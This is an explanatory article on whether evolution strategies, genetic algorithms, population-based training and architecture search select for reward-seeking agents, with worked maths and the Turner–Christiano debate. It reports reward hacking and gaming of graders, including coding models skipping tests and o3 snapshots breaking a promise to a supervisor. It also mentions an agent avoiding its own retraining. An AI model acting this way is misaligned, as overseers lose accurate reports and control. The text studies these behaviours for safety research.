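# Evolutionary and population-based training as selection for reward-seeking agents

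## What it means to select for a reward-seeking agent

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent's designers choose how to score its behaviour, and a training process uses that score, called the reward, to change the agent. Policy-gradient methods adjust a single network to make its well-rewarded actions more likely. Evolutionary and population-based methods run many agents, or many altered copies of one agent, score each one's overall performance, and use the scores to determine which of them shape the next round. An old worry in AI safety is that training might produce an agent that pursues the reward itself and does its task only as long as that earns reward. Scoring whole agents may or may not select for such an agent more directly than policy-gradient training does.

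Suppose a person trains a robot to put away trash by pressing a button each time a piece lands in the bin. Each press sends a reward to the training process, which alters the robot's network slightly, and after many presses the robot clears a room reliably. At least two different networks could produce this behaviour. One follows a rule like "if there is trash near the centre of the camera image, grab it and carry it to the bin". The other predicts which course of action will end in a button press, finds that binning trash will, and so bins trash. As long as binning trash is the only way to get a button press, both robots make the same movements and earn the same reward, so a designer could not tell them apart by watching them.

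Suppose someone leaves the button on a table, within reach of the robot's arm. The robot that predicts presses now has a quicker way to get one, so it presses the button itself and leaves the trash on the floor. The other robot goes on collecting trash. It may even have an accurate model of the button, including the fact that a press leads to reward and that reward alters its network, but having that model doesn't by itself make the robot press the button.

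The robot that keeps collecting trash is a task-pursuer, an agent that aims at the task, or at something that went along with reward in training, rather than at reward itself. The other robot is a reward-seeker, an agent that reliably chooses reward over getting the task done when it can't have both. This definition is behavioural, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward in its network or searching for ways to obtain it. For example, a robot with a strong reflex to hit that particular button, learned from a few lucky knocks, would count as a reward-seeker wherever the button was the source of reward. If a lever replaced the button, the reflex would no longer earn reward, but a robot that predicts reward would go for the lever once it had learned what the lever does.

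A single button press is weak evidence, though. A task-pursuer with enough foresight might take the button from the person just to stop anyone altering its network, and then never press it. The word "reliably" in the definition rules out that case, as well as accidents.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and it can be as simple as a lookup table or involve a long computation. The outer optimiser is the training process that changes or replaces agents according to their scores. The inner algorithm is the computation a trained agent carries out when it runs, and it may itself learn or plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the outer optimiser the base optimizer and the inner algorithm the learned algorithm. They reserve the term mesa-optimizer for a learned algorithm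 that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, because something can do a job well without searching. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle very well but runs no search for ways to do it.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish an agent's behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour, from its mesa-objective, which its inner search actually uses. In a room where the button is out of reach, "get trash into the bin" accurately describes what both robots do, but it describes the inner workings of only one.

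### Scoring well, exploiting the score, pursuing the score

At most, a successful outer optimiser directly produces an agent with a high score. Many different aims can lead to a high score, including some that nobody had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The designers' reward function gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but on those mazes it is identical to a function that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. An agent built around either function gets the maximum score. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show the difference.

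Something close to this has happened in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. Such an agent is a task-pursuer in the broad sense, because it aims at something that used to accompany reward. It is not pursuing the coin or reward itself, since it passes up both to reach the wall.

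An exploit is a way to score highly without doing what the designers intended, and reward hacking is behaviour that uses one, whatever the motive. In the standard example, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. A habit of steering toward targets, strengthened by points, is enough to explain this behaviour, without assuming that the agent wanted points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) excludes the CoastRunners agent from its class of reward-seekers for this reason. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a coding model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" every time without any reasoning about how its work earns reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker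 has no reason to exploit anything if its grader rewards exactly the intended behaviour, so it does the task as intended.

The remaining case is an agent whose inner algorithm models the score and pursues it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research build this into their definition of reward-seeking, which is the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be part of training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition allows for a model that seeks reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. It also covers both a model that treats approval as an end and one that collects approval to protect some other aim. The robot with the button reflex is a reward-seeker under the behavioural definition but not under this one,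 because no belief about a grader affects what it does. Finding that an agent chooses reward over the task therefore doesn't establish how it makes that choice.

Designers can identify a high-scoring agent from its score, but to detect an exploit they need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the reward, such as whether the boat crossed the finish line or whether the program works when a person runs it. Neither measurement reveals what the inner algorithm is aiming at. Testing that requires changing what earns reward, or what the agent believes earns reward, while holding the rest as steady as possible, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. If the points in CoastRunners were moved from the targets to the finish line, a boat that steers by habit would keep looping until further training broke the habit, while a boat that models the scoring would head for the finish line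 as soon as it had the new rule.

Højmark and colleagues did roughly this with language models. They took two copies of a model and trained each a little further on synthetic documents (invented news articles, memos, textbooks) written as though certain claims were true. In one copy's documents the automated grader prefers some feature f of computer code, say a compact way of building lists, and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents the two preferences swap places. The measure is then a difference of rates:

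gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users want not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, users want f)

A large positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference. Planting opposed preferences matters because, when the researchers planted only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a shift toward f could have come from trying to please the user. Planting the belief through training rather than the prompt also matters, because models sometimes recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

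The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when the documents described it as rewarding honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. Because the task stayed the same and only the model's belief about the grader differed, these results provide evidence about the mechanism, which a score or a list of exploits could not do. But they cover a narrow range of tasks, each rate comes from a single round of document training, and the researchers concede that some unnoticed feature of the documents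 might favour one party over another.

The same measurement shows how exploiting and pursuing can be related but distinct. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models to reward-hack. In one, a version of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other, a version of Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note that this difference matched Redwood's own impression of how deeply each model had taken up hacking.

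Evidence can also come from inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite work by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and when they pushed the model's activity away from it, both the behaviour and the training reward changed. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. "To get a higher reward I should do X" may loosely mean "to do this well", and a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

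Reward-seeking may also be harder to train away than the CoinRun failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, running to the wall became less common, because those levels no longer rewarded it. But a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates what its grader will reward collects full reward on any new levels the designers add. Højmark and colleagues argue that training therefore cannot penalise the underlying strategy.

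### Reward as a filter and reward as a reshaping signal

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the common comparison between ordinary reinforcement learning and training a dog with biscuits. The dog likes biscuits, learns that sitting produces them, and sits to get more. In reinforcement learning, the network acts for a number of episodes, a reward function scores what it did, and the training process adjusts the network's parameters to make the better actions more likely, but nothing gives the reward to the network. The post offers a grimmer analogy, in which someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, and kills the others. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever been given a biscuit.

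Selection by reward filters agents by keeping any that earn enough reward, regardless of why they behave as they do. On the original CoinRun levels, it is as likely to keep an agent that always runs right as one that heads for the coin. When the trash robot can't reach its button, selection is likewise as likely to keep an agent that seeks reward as one that pursues the task.

The other picture focuses on what happens inside a single agent. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process of working out which actions or computations were responsible for a reward, then strengthens what led up to the bite: the thought that the shop is close by, the pleasant prospect of seeing friends, the movement of hand to mouth. It strengthens the thought "this is going to be so rewarding" only if the person was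 also thinking that. Reward here is a signal that reshapes the agent's computations, and its effect depends on which computations were running when it arrived. The same press of a reward button could reinforce recognizing trash in one robot and predicting the press in another. Some people have used this picture to argue against expecting reward-seekers.

Both pictures can be true of the same training run, but they don't fit every method equally well. A dog breeder only has to see which dogs sit, without knowing how their brains produce sitting. This is much like a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of agents, copies the best and mutates the copies. Policy-gradient training uses more information, because it takes into account how small changes to the network's parameters would alter the chance of the actions it took. That is more like studying one dog's brain while it sits and then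 adjusting the connections involved. The LessWrong post describes policy-gradient training in the language of selection, but its example of a hundred dogs fits evolutionary methods better.

An experiment with the trash robot could test whether the chance of ending up with a reward-seeker depends on which picture fits the training method. Two teams start with the same network design, the same rooms and the same person at the button. One team trains a single robot by policy gradient and the other breeds a population, and both stop when their robots clear rooms equally well. They repeat this many times. Then someone puts the button within each robot's reach and, if the robot presses it, replaces the button with a lever to see whether the robot switches to the lever. If the two methods produce reward-seekers about equally often, the pictures are two ways of describing one process. Otherwise,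 the difference must come from how each method turns a score into a changed agent.

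## How each training method turns a score into a changed agent

Training methods differ in what they vary, what they score, what they change, and how much a single change can alter an agent. These differences determine whether a score applies to a whole agent or to small pieces of its behaviour.

An agent's weights, or parameters, are the numbers in its network that determine how it turns observations into actions. The letter θ stands for the full list of weights, which can run to billions. An episode is one complete run through the task, such as playing one game or picking up the trash in one room. F(θ) is the average total reward per episode for a network with weights θ.

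### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method varies the agent's actions. At each step the network produces a probability for every available action, and the agent samples one according to those probabilities. A robot with the same weights in the same room may therefore grab a bottle on one attempt and drive past it on the next.

The score is the reward that followed the sampled actions. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs a batch of episodes and computes

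gradient = average over episodes of (R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(aₜ)

Here R is the episode's total reward, aₜ is the action the agent took at step t, and p(aₜ) is the probability the network had given to that action. The sum runs over every step of the episode. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the log of the probability rises as that weight increases. The baseline b is usually something like the average reward of recent episodes. Training adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights θ, which makes an episode's actions more likely if R was above b and less likely if it was below.

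Suppose the trash robot has a single weight, which controls its probability of grabbing a piece of trash, and that probability is currently 0.2. Under the standard formula for turning a weight into a probability, the slope of log p is 0.8 if the robot grabs and −0.2 if it doesn't. Grabbing earns 1 and not grabbing earns 0. Without a baseline, an episode with a grab pushes the weight up by 0.8 and an episode without one leaves it unchanged, which averages to 0.16. With a baseline of 0.2, the pushes are 0.64 and 0.04, which also average to 0.16 but vary less from episode to episode, so training needs fewer episodes to estimate the same direction.

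Only one network changes. Each of its weights is adjusted according to how it affects the probabilities of the actions the agent took, so a weight with no effect on them does not change.

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses two descendants of REINFORCE, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises both before comparing them with an evolutionary method. The model's actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it writes, and an episode is one response. PPO usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict future reward, and uses the prediction as a baseline. It also clips its objective, so that once an action's probability has moved a certain distance from its old value, moving it further in that update doesn't improve the objective. GRPO has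 no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the rest of the group. The responses all come from the same network, and the update changes that network's weights, so the group is not a population of competing agents.

Each step of any of these methods changes the agent only slightly, and actions the agent never samples contribute nothing to the gradient. If the robot never presses its reward button during training, training can't directly strengthen pressing it, although a change that makes the robot better at grabbing bottles may also make it more likely to grab a button.

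### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) date from the 1960s. At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) brought them into deep reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks to play 51 Atari games, taking about an hour per game on 720 processors. The networks scored higher than the published results of A3C, a leading policy-gradient method of the time, on 23 games and lower on 28.

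ES varies the weights instead of the actions. It makes N copies of the network with weights θ and adds random noise to each. Copy n has weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy keeps its weights for a whole episode, so if the noise makes it veer left at doorways, it does so every time.

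Each copy's score is its total reward Rₙ. Which of its actions earned the reward, and when, makes no difference. The training process then changes θ as follows:

new θ = θ + (α / (N σ)) × Σ Rₙ εₙ

The learning rate α scales the step. Each perturbation moves θ in its own direction, in proportion to the reward its copy earned. The process then discards all N copies and starts the next round from the new θ, a network it has never run.

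If a network has one weight, set at 0, and σ is 0.1, then two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 have weights of 0.1 and −0.1. If they earn rewards of 5 and 3, the sum of each reward times its ε is 5 − 3 = 2, and the original weight moves by α × 2 / (2 × 0.1) = 10α. The rewards differ by 2 and the weights by 0.2, which gives a slope of 10, so the update is the learning rate α times the measured slope. Salimans and colleagues used mirrored pairs like this one to reduce the noise in the estimate.

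With enough copies, the update points up the slope of a particular function:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over random ε

J(θ) is the average reward of randomly perturbed copies of the network, where F(θ) is the reward of the unperturbed network alone. Salimans and colleagues describe it as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original objective. To see why ES follows the slope of J, think of θ as the centre of a cloud of networks. Moving the centre doesn't change the reward of any particular network x in the cloud, but it does change how often x turns up. The slope of the log of that frequency, as the centre moves, is (x − θ)/σ², and since x = θ + σε, this equals ε/σ. Weighting each network's reward by this slope gives

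∇J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ

which is what the ES update estimates from N samples. ES is therefore a form of gradient ascent, and the contrast between "evolution" and "gradients" is misleading here. It climbs the smoothed function J, using only the scores of complete episodes, and needs no slopes from inside the network.

The ES formula resembles the one for REINFORCE in that both multiply a reward by the gradient of a log probability. REINFORCE samples an action at every step, while ES samples an entire network once per episode. ES therefore behaves like a policy-gradient method for an agent that makes only one choice per episode, which network to be. As a result, the ES estimate doesn't grow noisier just because an episode contains more steps, while the REINFORCE estimate generally does.

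Smoothing can provide a slope where the original function has none. Suppose F is 0 when a single weight is below 1 and 1 when it is above. At a weight of 0, the slope of F is zero, so a method that relied on it would never move. With σ = 1, about 16% of perturbed copies land above 1 and earn the reward. J is therefore 0.16 at that point and rises by about 0.24 per unit of weight, so ES increases the weight toward 1. Policy gradients also smooth the problem, by adding randomness to the actions. Both methods can make progress on a task with abrupt successes and failures, as long as some of the random variations succeed.

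Implementations usually adjust the rewards before applying the update. Salimans and colleagues replaced each reward with its rank among the copies, which limits the influence of any one extreme score. Qiu and colleagues subtracted the mean reward and divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. They also folded the update's 1/σ factor into the learning rate. They applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and had each perturbed copy always choose its most probable next token, so that differences in score came from the weights and not from random sampling. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy with ES, against 20.1% with PPO and 32.5% with the better of two GRPO runs. The puzzle is one narrow task, but the results make ES relevant to training large models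 today.

This took 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Each step is a weighted sum of the perturbations, so with 30 copies it can only combine 30 random directions out of billions. How closely the step follows the slope of J depends on the number of copies and the noise in their scores. The step is also usually small, so a copy that does something remarkable shifts the centre only slightly toward itself and can't become the next agent outright.

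### A mutation-only genetic algorithm

Later in 2017, *Deep Neuroevolution*, by Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, tested whether evolution could train deep networks without any gradient. The team counted ES as a gradient-based method, for the reason just given, and used a genetic algorithm that they kept as simple as they could. Many genetic algorithms combine the weights of two parents, but this one only copies one parent's weights and mutates them.

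It varies the weights in the same way as ES, by adding random noise σε to a list of weights. The starting points are different, though, because the population has many parents where ES has one centre. The first generation consists of networks with random weights. The algorithm then repeats the following cycle:

1. Run every network in the population and record its total reward.
2. Rank the networks and keep the top T as parents.
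3. Fill the next generation by repeatedly picking one of the parents at random, copying it, and adding noise to the copy's weights.
4. Add one unmodified copy of the best network, which the field calls the elite.

For Atari, Such and colleagues used a population of 1,000 plus the elite, with the 20 highest-scoring networks as parents. Each parent has about 50 children on average, and the other 980 or so networks have none. All 20 parents have the same chance of being picked in step 3, however much their scores differ. Because a high score in a single episode may be luck, the team ran each of the ten highest scorers through 30 more episodes before choosing the elite.

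What the score changes is the membership of the population. It never adjusts the weights inside a network. The team's method of storing networks makes this plain. After g generations, a network's weights are

θ = θ₀ + σ(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_g)

where θ₀ is a random starting point and each ε is one random mutation in the network's line of descent. A computer can regenerate all of these from the seeds of its random number generator, so the team stored a network with over 4 million weights as a short list of seeds, in a few thousand bytes. Reward doesn't appear in the sum. It determined which lists survived, while in ES and policy gradients it sets the size and direction of each change.

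In the Atari runs, one mutation typically moved each weight by about 0.002. Even a mutation this small can carry a child network past a patch of low-scoring weights that would stop a method that follows the local slope, because the child only has to score well at its new weights. The search reaches further in the first generation, across the whole range of networks that random initialisation can produce.

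That range included some surprisingly good players. As a check on the genetic algorithm, the researchers generated networks at random and kept the best, with no mutation or inheritance. In the game Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and then go inside. One random network did all of this and scored 3,620. Its median score over 200 new starts was 3,170, so its success didn't depend on one lucky sequence of moves. DQN, a well-known method that learns to estimate the value of each action, averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. Nothing had rewarded the random network before the researchers picked it, so selection can find a complex behaviour that is already complete, without building it up from rewarded parts.

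These finds aren't necessarily common. Such and colleagues suggest that some Atari games are easier than they seemed from the leading methods' scores, but the genetic algorithm still outscored random search on all 13 games they tried. On a harder problem, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and performed slightly worse.

### Population-based training

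Population-based training (PBT) combines gradient training with copying better-scoring agents. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient training depends on, such as the learning rate and the size of the bonus for keeping actions varied. The best values are hard to guess and may change during training. PBT adjusts them during a single round of parallel training, which avoids a full new run for each guess.

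Two things vary across the population. Each member has its own settings, and each has its own weights, which diverge from the others' as it trains. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 members. A common form of the cycle goes like this:

1. Every member trains by gradient for an interval, here between 1 and 10 million steps, using its own settings.
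2. The outer loop scores each member, here by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. The outer loop overwrites each member in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training resumes.

In the original version, members don't have to stay in sync, so each can go through steps 2 to 4 whenever it has trained for long enough. In the fourth step, only overwritten members get new settings, and *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) does the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) instead describes changing every member's settings.

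The third step of PBT copies weights as well as settings. If it copied only settings, each network would still be entirely the product of its own gradient training, and the outer loop could influence what the network learned only by changing how it learned. Copying weights passes everything the winner has learned to the loser, including habits that had nothing to do with the winner's score. Krueger and colleagues stress this point because copying weights lets the outer loop select directly for weights that produce a particular behaviour, and they tested how that affects a learner's incentives.

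Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying weights and copying settings separately on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of tasks in a simulated 3D world. The full method, which copies both, scored highest on three levels, and copying weights alone scored highest on the fourth. On two levels, copying settings alone did much worse than training the same number of agents independently. They also traced the agents' ancestry. In each of the two runs they plotted, every agent alive at the end descended from a single starting agent, though several branches survived for a long time before only one remained.

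The outer loop's score doesn't have to be differentiable or match the quantity that gradient descent improves. In one experiment, researchers trained translation models with gradient descent as usual, while the outer loop selected among them by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

A toy problem of maximising 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, illustrates how this can work. One worker's gradient shrinks only x and the other's shrinks only y. Left alone, each worker brings its own variable to zero and stalls at a score of about 0.4. If the worse worker copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly alters its direction, progress on x and y adds up, and the pair reaches the maximum. Most of the improvement came from the copying and little from the altered directions. Selection moved the population toward an objective that neither gradient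 optimised.

Within an interval, gradient training changes a member's weights in small steps. When the outer loop overwrites a member, it replaces those weights with another member's, however different they are. PBT can therefore spread an unusual agent through the population quickly, but only after gradient training has produced it.

The settings change by 20% at a time and depend on which members score best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this greedy selection can leave networks trained with PBT worse than those trained on a good hand-written schedule, which often keeps the learning rate high for a long stretch before lowering it.

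*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* describes a weakness that appears late in training, when the outer loop may already have overwritten members that started more slowly but would have ended up better.

### Architecture search

Architecture search varies how many layers a network has, how large they are, and how they connect. Researchers have tried to automate these choices since the late 1980s, but the idea drew wide attention only after Zoph and Le applied it to image recognition at Google Brain in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

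"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" used one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks, one design choice at a time. The system built each network with random weights, trained it on 45,000 labelled images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The controller's reward was the cube of the network's best accuracy near the end of training. The controller learned by REINFORCE, with its design choices as the actions and a moving average of earlier networks' accuracies as the baseline. The system trained 800 networks at a time and tried 12,800 designs in all.

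A design can't classify an image or clear a room until it has weights, so the score belongs to the design and its training together. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, express this as one optimisation inside another:

choose the design a with the lowest L_val(w(a), a), where w(a) are the weights with the lowest L_train(w, a)

L_train is the network's error on the training data, and L_val is its error on data kept out of training. For a reinforcement learning agent, the outer score could be the reward the agent earns after training. A design that learns quickly may outscore one that would have been better after a longer run.

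The search uses the score to decide which designs to propose next, and it usually discards the trained weights. *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021), which compares controllers trained by PPO and REINFORCE, retrains the best designs from scratch before testing them. The main exception is a family of faster methods that share weights among similar designs, so the search doesn't have to train each one from scratch. White and colleagues note that the popular one-shot methods no longer choose designs and estimate their performance in separate steps.

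A single step can produce a very different network, chosen from a set of possible designs that ranges in size from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. But when the search discards the weights, the new network inherits nothing the previous one learned. The search could still favour a design that scored well because it tended to produce reward-seekers, but each new network would have to become a reward-seeker through its own training.

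Architecture search is also named for what it searches rather than how it uses scores. Zoph and Le trained their controller with policy gradients, while other systems breed designs with an evolutionary algorithm.

### Copying winners and averaging over perturbations

| Method | What varies | What earns the score | What changes | Reach of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Actions drawn from one network | The sampled actions | That network's weights, according to their influence on the actions | A short move, based on behaviour the agent already shows |
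| ES | Weights around one centre | Each perturbed copy, over a whole episode | The centre, by a reward-weighted sum of the perturbations | A short move in a combination of N random directions |
| Genetic algorithm | Weights of mutated copies of many parents | Each whole network | Which networks have offspring | One mutation from a parent, with no need for a slope |
| PBT | Settings, and weights through separate training | Each member's recent performance | The weights and settings of the weakest members | Short gradient steps, then a jump to another member's weights |
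| Architecture search | Network designs | A design together with its training | Which designs the search tries next | A different design, usually with fresh random weights |

ES and the genetic algorithm look nearly identical until the networks are scored. Both add random noise to weights and run each resulting network for whole episodes. The genetic algorithm then copies the highest-scoring networks, as does PBT when it overwrites its weakest members. ES instead averages over the perturbations and keeps none of the networks it tested.

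Suppose a robot with one weight faces a pillar. At a weight of 0 it drives straight into the pillar and earns nothing. Two perturbed copies, with ε = +1 and ε = −1, pass on the right and left respectively, and each earns 10. A genetic algorithm copies either or both, and the next generation gets past the pillar. The ES update multiplies each perturbation by its score, so 10 × (+1) and 10 × (−1) cancel and the weight stays at 0. ES maximises the average score of the perturbed copies, which is already 10, even though the unperturbed robot crashes. In practice the random perturbations wouldn't balance exactly, and ES would drift to one side.

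Such and colleagues saw a difference of this kind in a maze where a simulated robot earned more reward for a shorter final straight-line distance to the goal. This reward is deceptive because the direct route leads into dead ends. Robots trained with the genetic algorithm passed through a narrow corridor and got stuck in a dead end beyond it. Those trained with ES got stuck near an earlier dead end in 8 of 10 runs, apparently because ES couldn't reliably learn to pass through the corridor. The researchers believe averaging was the cause. If one perturbed copy gets further down the corridor while the others hit the walls, the average reward falls, and ES doesn't move in that copy's direction. They didn't isolate this cause, and different ES settings might have done better, but the explanation fits the mathematics of J.

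Under ES, a trait has to raise the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of slightly different networks to spread. Under a genetic algorithm, a single network that has the trait and scores well enough can pass it on, along with everything else in its weights. Mutation puts some pressure on fragile traits, because each child differs slightly from its parent and most of the children may lose whatever made the parent successful. But with about 50 children per parent, one child that keeps the trait can be enough to pass it on, and the elite is copied without mutation. PBT copies weights without adding noise, so the trait arrives intact, but it then has to survive the next interval of gradient training.

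## Whether selection for reward favours agents that want reward

All of these methods favour agents, or changes to agents, that earn more reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, argued in 2022 that this doesn't necessarily mean they favour agents that want reward.

### Selection for whatever accompanies reward

While the trash robot's button is out of reach, reward-seekers and task-pursuers get the same reward, so selection favours neither. Turner argues more generally that if reward always comes with certain other things, such as trash landing in the bin, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for those things.

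One objection is that, early in training, the robot might think "if I put this away, I'll get reward", and the reward would then strengthen that thought. Turner imagined the robot working in a room with blue walls, and asked why anyone would expect the robot to think this rather than "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". Both predictions come true every time, and the robot can do the job without making either.

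Turner also offered biological evolution as a counterexample. Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or by helping its relatives. It produced people who want food, sex, company and often children, but hardly anyone who plans their life around spreading genes. So selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it. Turner accepted that reinforcement learning might still produce reward-seekers, but said that someone who expects it to needs a further reason.

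Textbook theorems seem to give a reason to expect trained agents to seek reward, but Turner replied that they rest on conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. The theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each situation is, and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. After enough rounds, a large enough reward on the far side of the world will draw the agent there. But an agent that never tries the actions leading to that reward need not learn to seek it, just as a person who never tries a drug need not become addicted to it.

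He expected intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as a weaker value alongside others. He also conceded that varied training might encourage reward-seeking. If one agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward, while only mazes strengthen maze-solving. But he thought such training would select just as strongly for agents that simply do each task.

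In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a separate model of the world. That restriction leaves out genetic algorithms and the outer loop of population-based training, but part of the argument still applies to them. His claims about which thoughts get strengthened depend on how policy gradients assign credit, while his point about the things that accompany reward depends only on the scores. If trash and reward coincide in every episode, someone breeding robots can't separate pursuing trash from pursuing reward any better than someone training one robot by gradient.

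Large language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, before they learn from reward. That text includes material on exams, graders and reinforcement learning itself. Turner made a bigger concession in a remark he added in 2025. He wrote that he hadn't appreciated in 2022 that pretraining would make thoughts about reward available so early, and that training on human ratings might well reinforce them. He still saw the outcome as a question for experiments.

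### When reward and the task come apart

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, disagreed with Turner in 2022. He argued that once an agent has a sophisticated understanding of its situation, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to select this way of choosing over time, possibly by gradually strengthening the parts of a policy that track reward.

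Christiano's argument depends on reward being an imperfect measure of the task. For example, a human rater may overlook a mistake, or a set of tests may miss a bug. He thought that designers would have to take extraordinary care to prevent such errors, so ordinary training would contain many cases in which the best-rewarded action isn't quite the intended one. The agent wouldn't need to discover a way to trigger its reward directly.

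He also thought gradient descent could find thoughts about reward even if the agent wasn't having them yet. The language model GPT-3 began with random weights, but training it to predict text produced something that tracks the meaning of words. Turner answered that text prediction gives the network an exact target for each word, while reinforcement learning works from what the agent happened to do. To learn to turn right at an exit but not at a wall, a network has to compute features that distinguish exits from walls, but nothing about where the computer stores the reward. He added that an agent able to foresee its own retraining might avoid experiences that would change it.

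Christiano accepted that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible policy and that his argument was not a theorem. But he said that if one way of thinking earns more reward than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to favour it.

Turner's argument fits a robot whose reward always matches the task, while Christiano's fits a language model whose grader makes mistakes the model can learn to anticipate. This difference in training set-up doesn't resolve their disagreement about mechanism, but much of the rest depends on how often reward fails to match the task, and by how much.

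### Human evolution as evidence

The dispute over evolution involves two easily confused comparisons. One treats a single human brain as the learner and whatever signal strengthens behaviour during a lifetime as its reward. The other treats evolution as the outer optimiser and genetic fitness as the score.

Christiano gave little weight to the observation that people don't live for the brain's reward signal, because he thought brains contain other machinery besides reward learning that could explain it. He agreed that people pursue genetic fitness badly, but he thought they have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. Turner's narrower argument from evolution still holds, because he needed only one case in which selection for something failed to produce agents that pursue it.

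People who see a wide gap between human aims and genetic fitness often point to sperm donation. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate at every opportunity, and almost nobody does. Others reply that human aims should instead be compared with the behaviour that evolution selected. Ancestors who wanted sex, liked rich food and cared for their children left more descendants, and their descendants still want those things. On this view, people resemble the CoinRun agents that kept running to the wall after the coin had moved, because both continue to do what worked before.

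Turner has objected to using "reward function" for both evolution and an algorithm like PPO, because the two use their scores differently. This weakens the comparison between evolution and policy gradients, but it matters less for a genetic algorithm, which, like evolution, copies or drops whole agents.

Evolution has scored whole organisms for a long time without producing fitness-maximisers, but this is weak evidence that evolutionary training won't produce reward-seekers. Nobody had a clear concept of inclusive fitness until biologists worked it out in the twentieth century, so none of our ancestors could have aimed at it, and selection can't favour a variant that never arises. Sperm banks, which offer a direct way to increase fitness, have existed for only a few human generations. A language model, by contrast, can learn the concept of a grader in pretraining, and its training tasks may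 contain exploits from the start of training.

### How much reward the exploits must add

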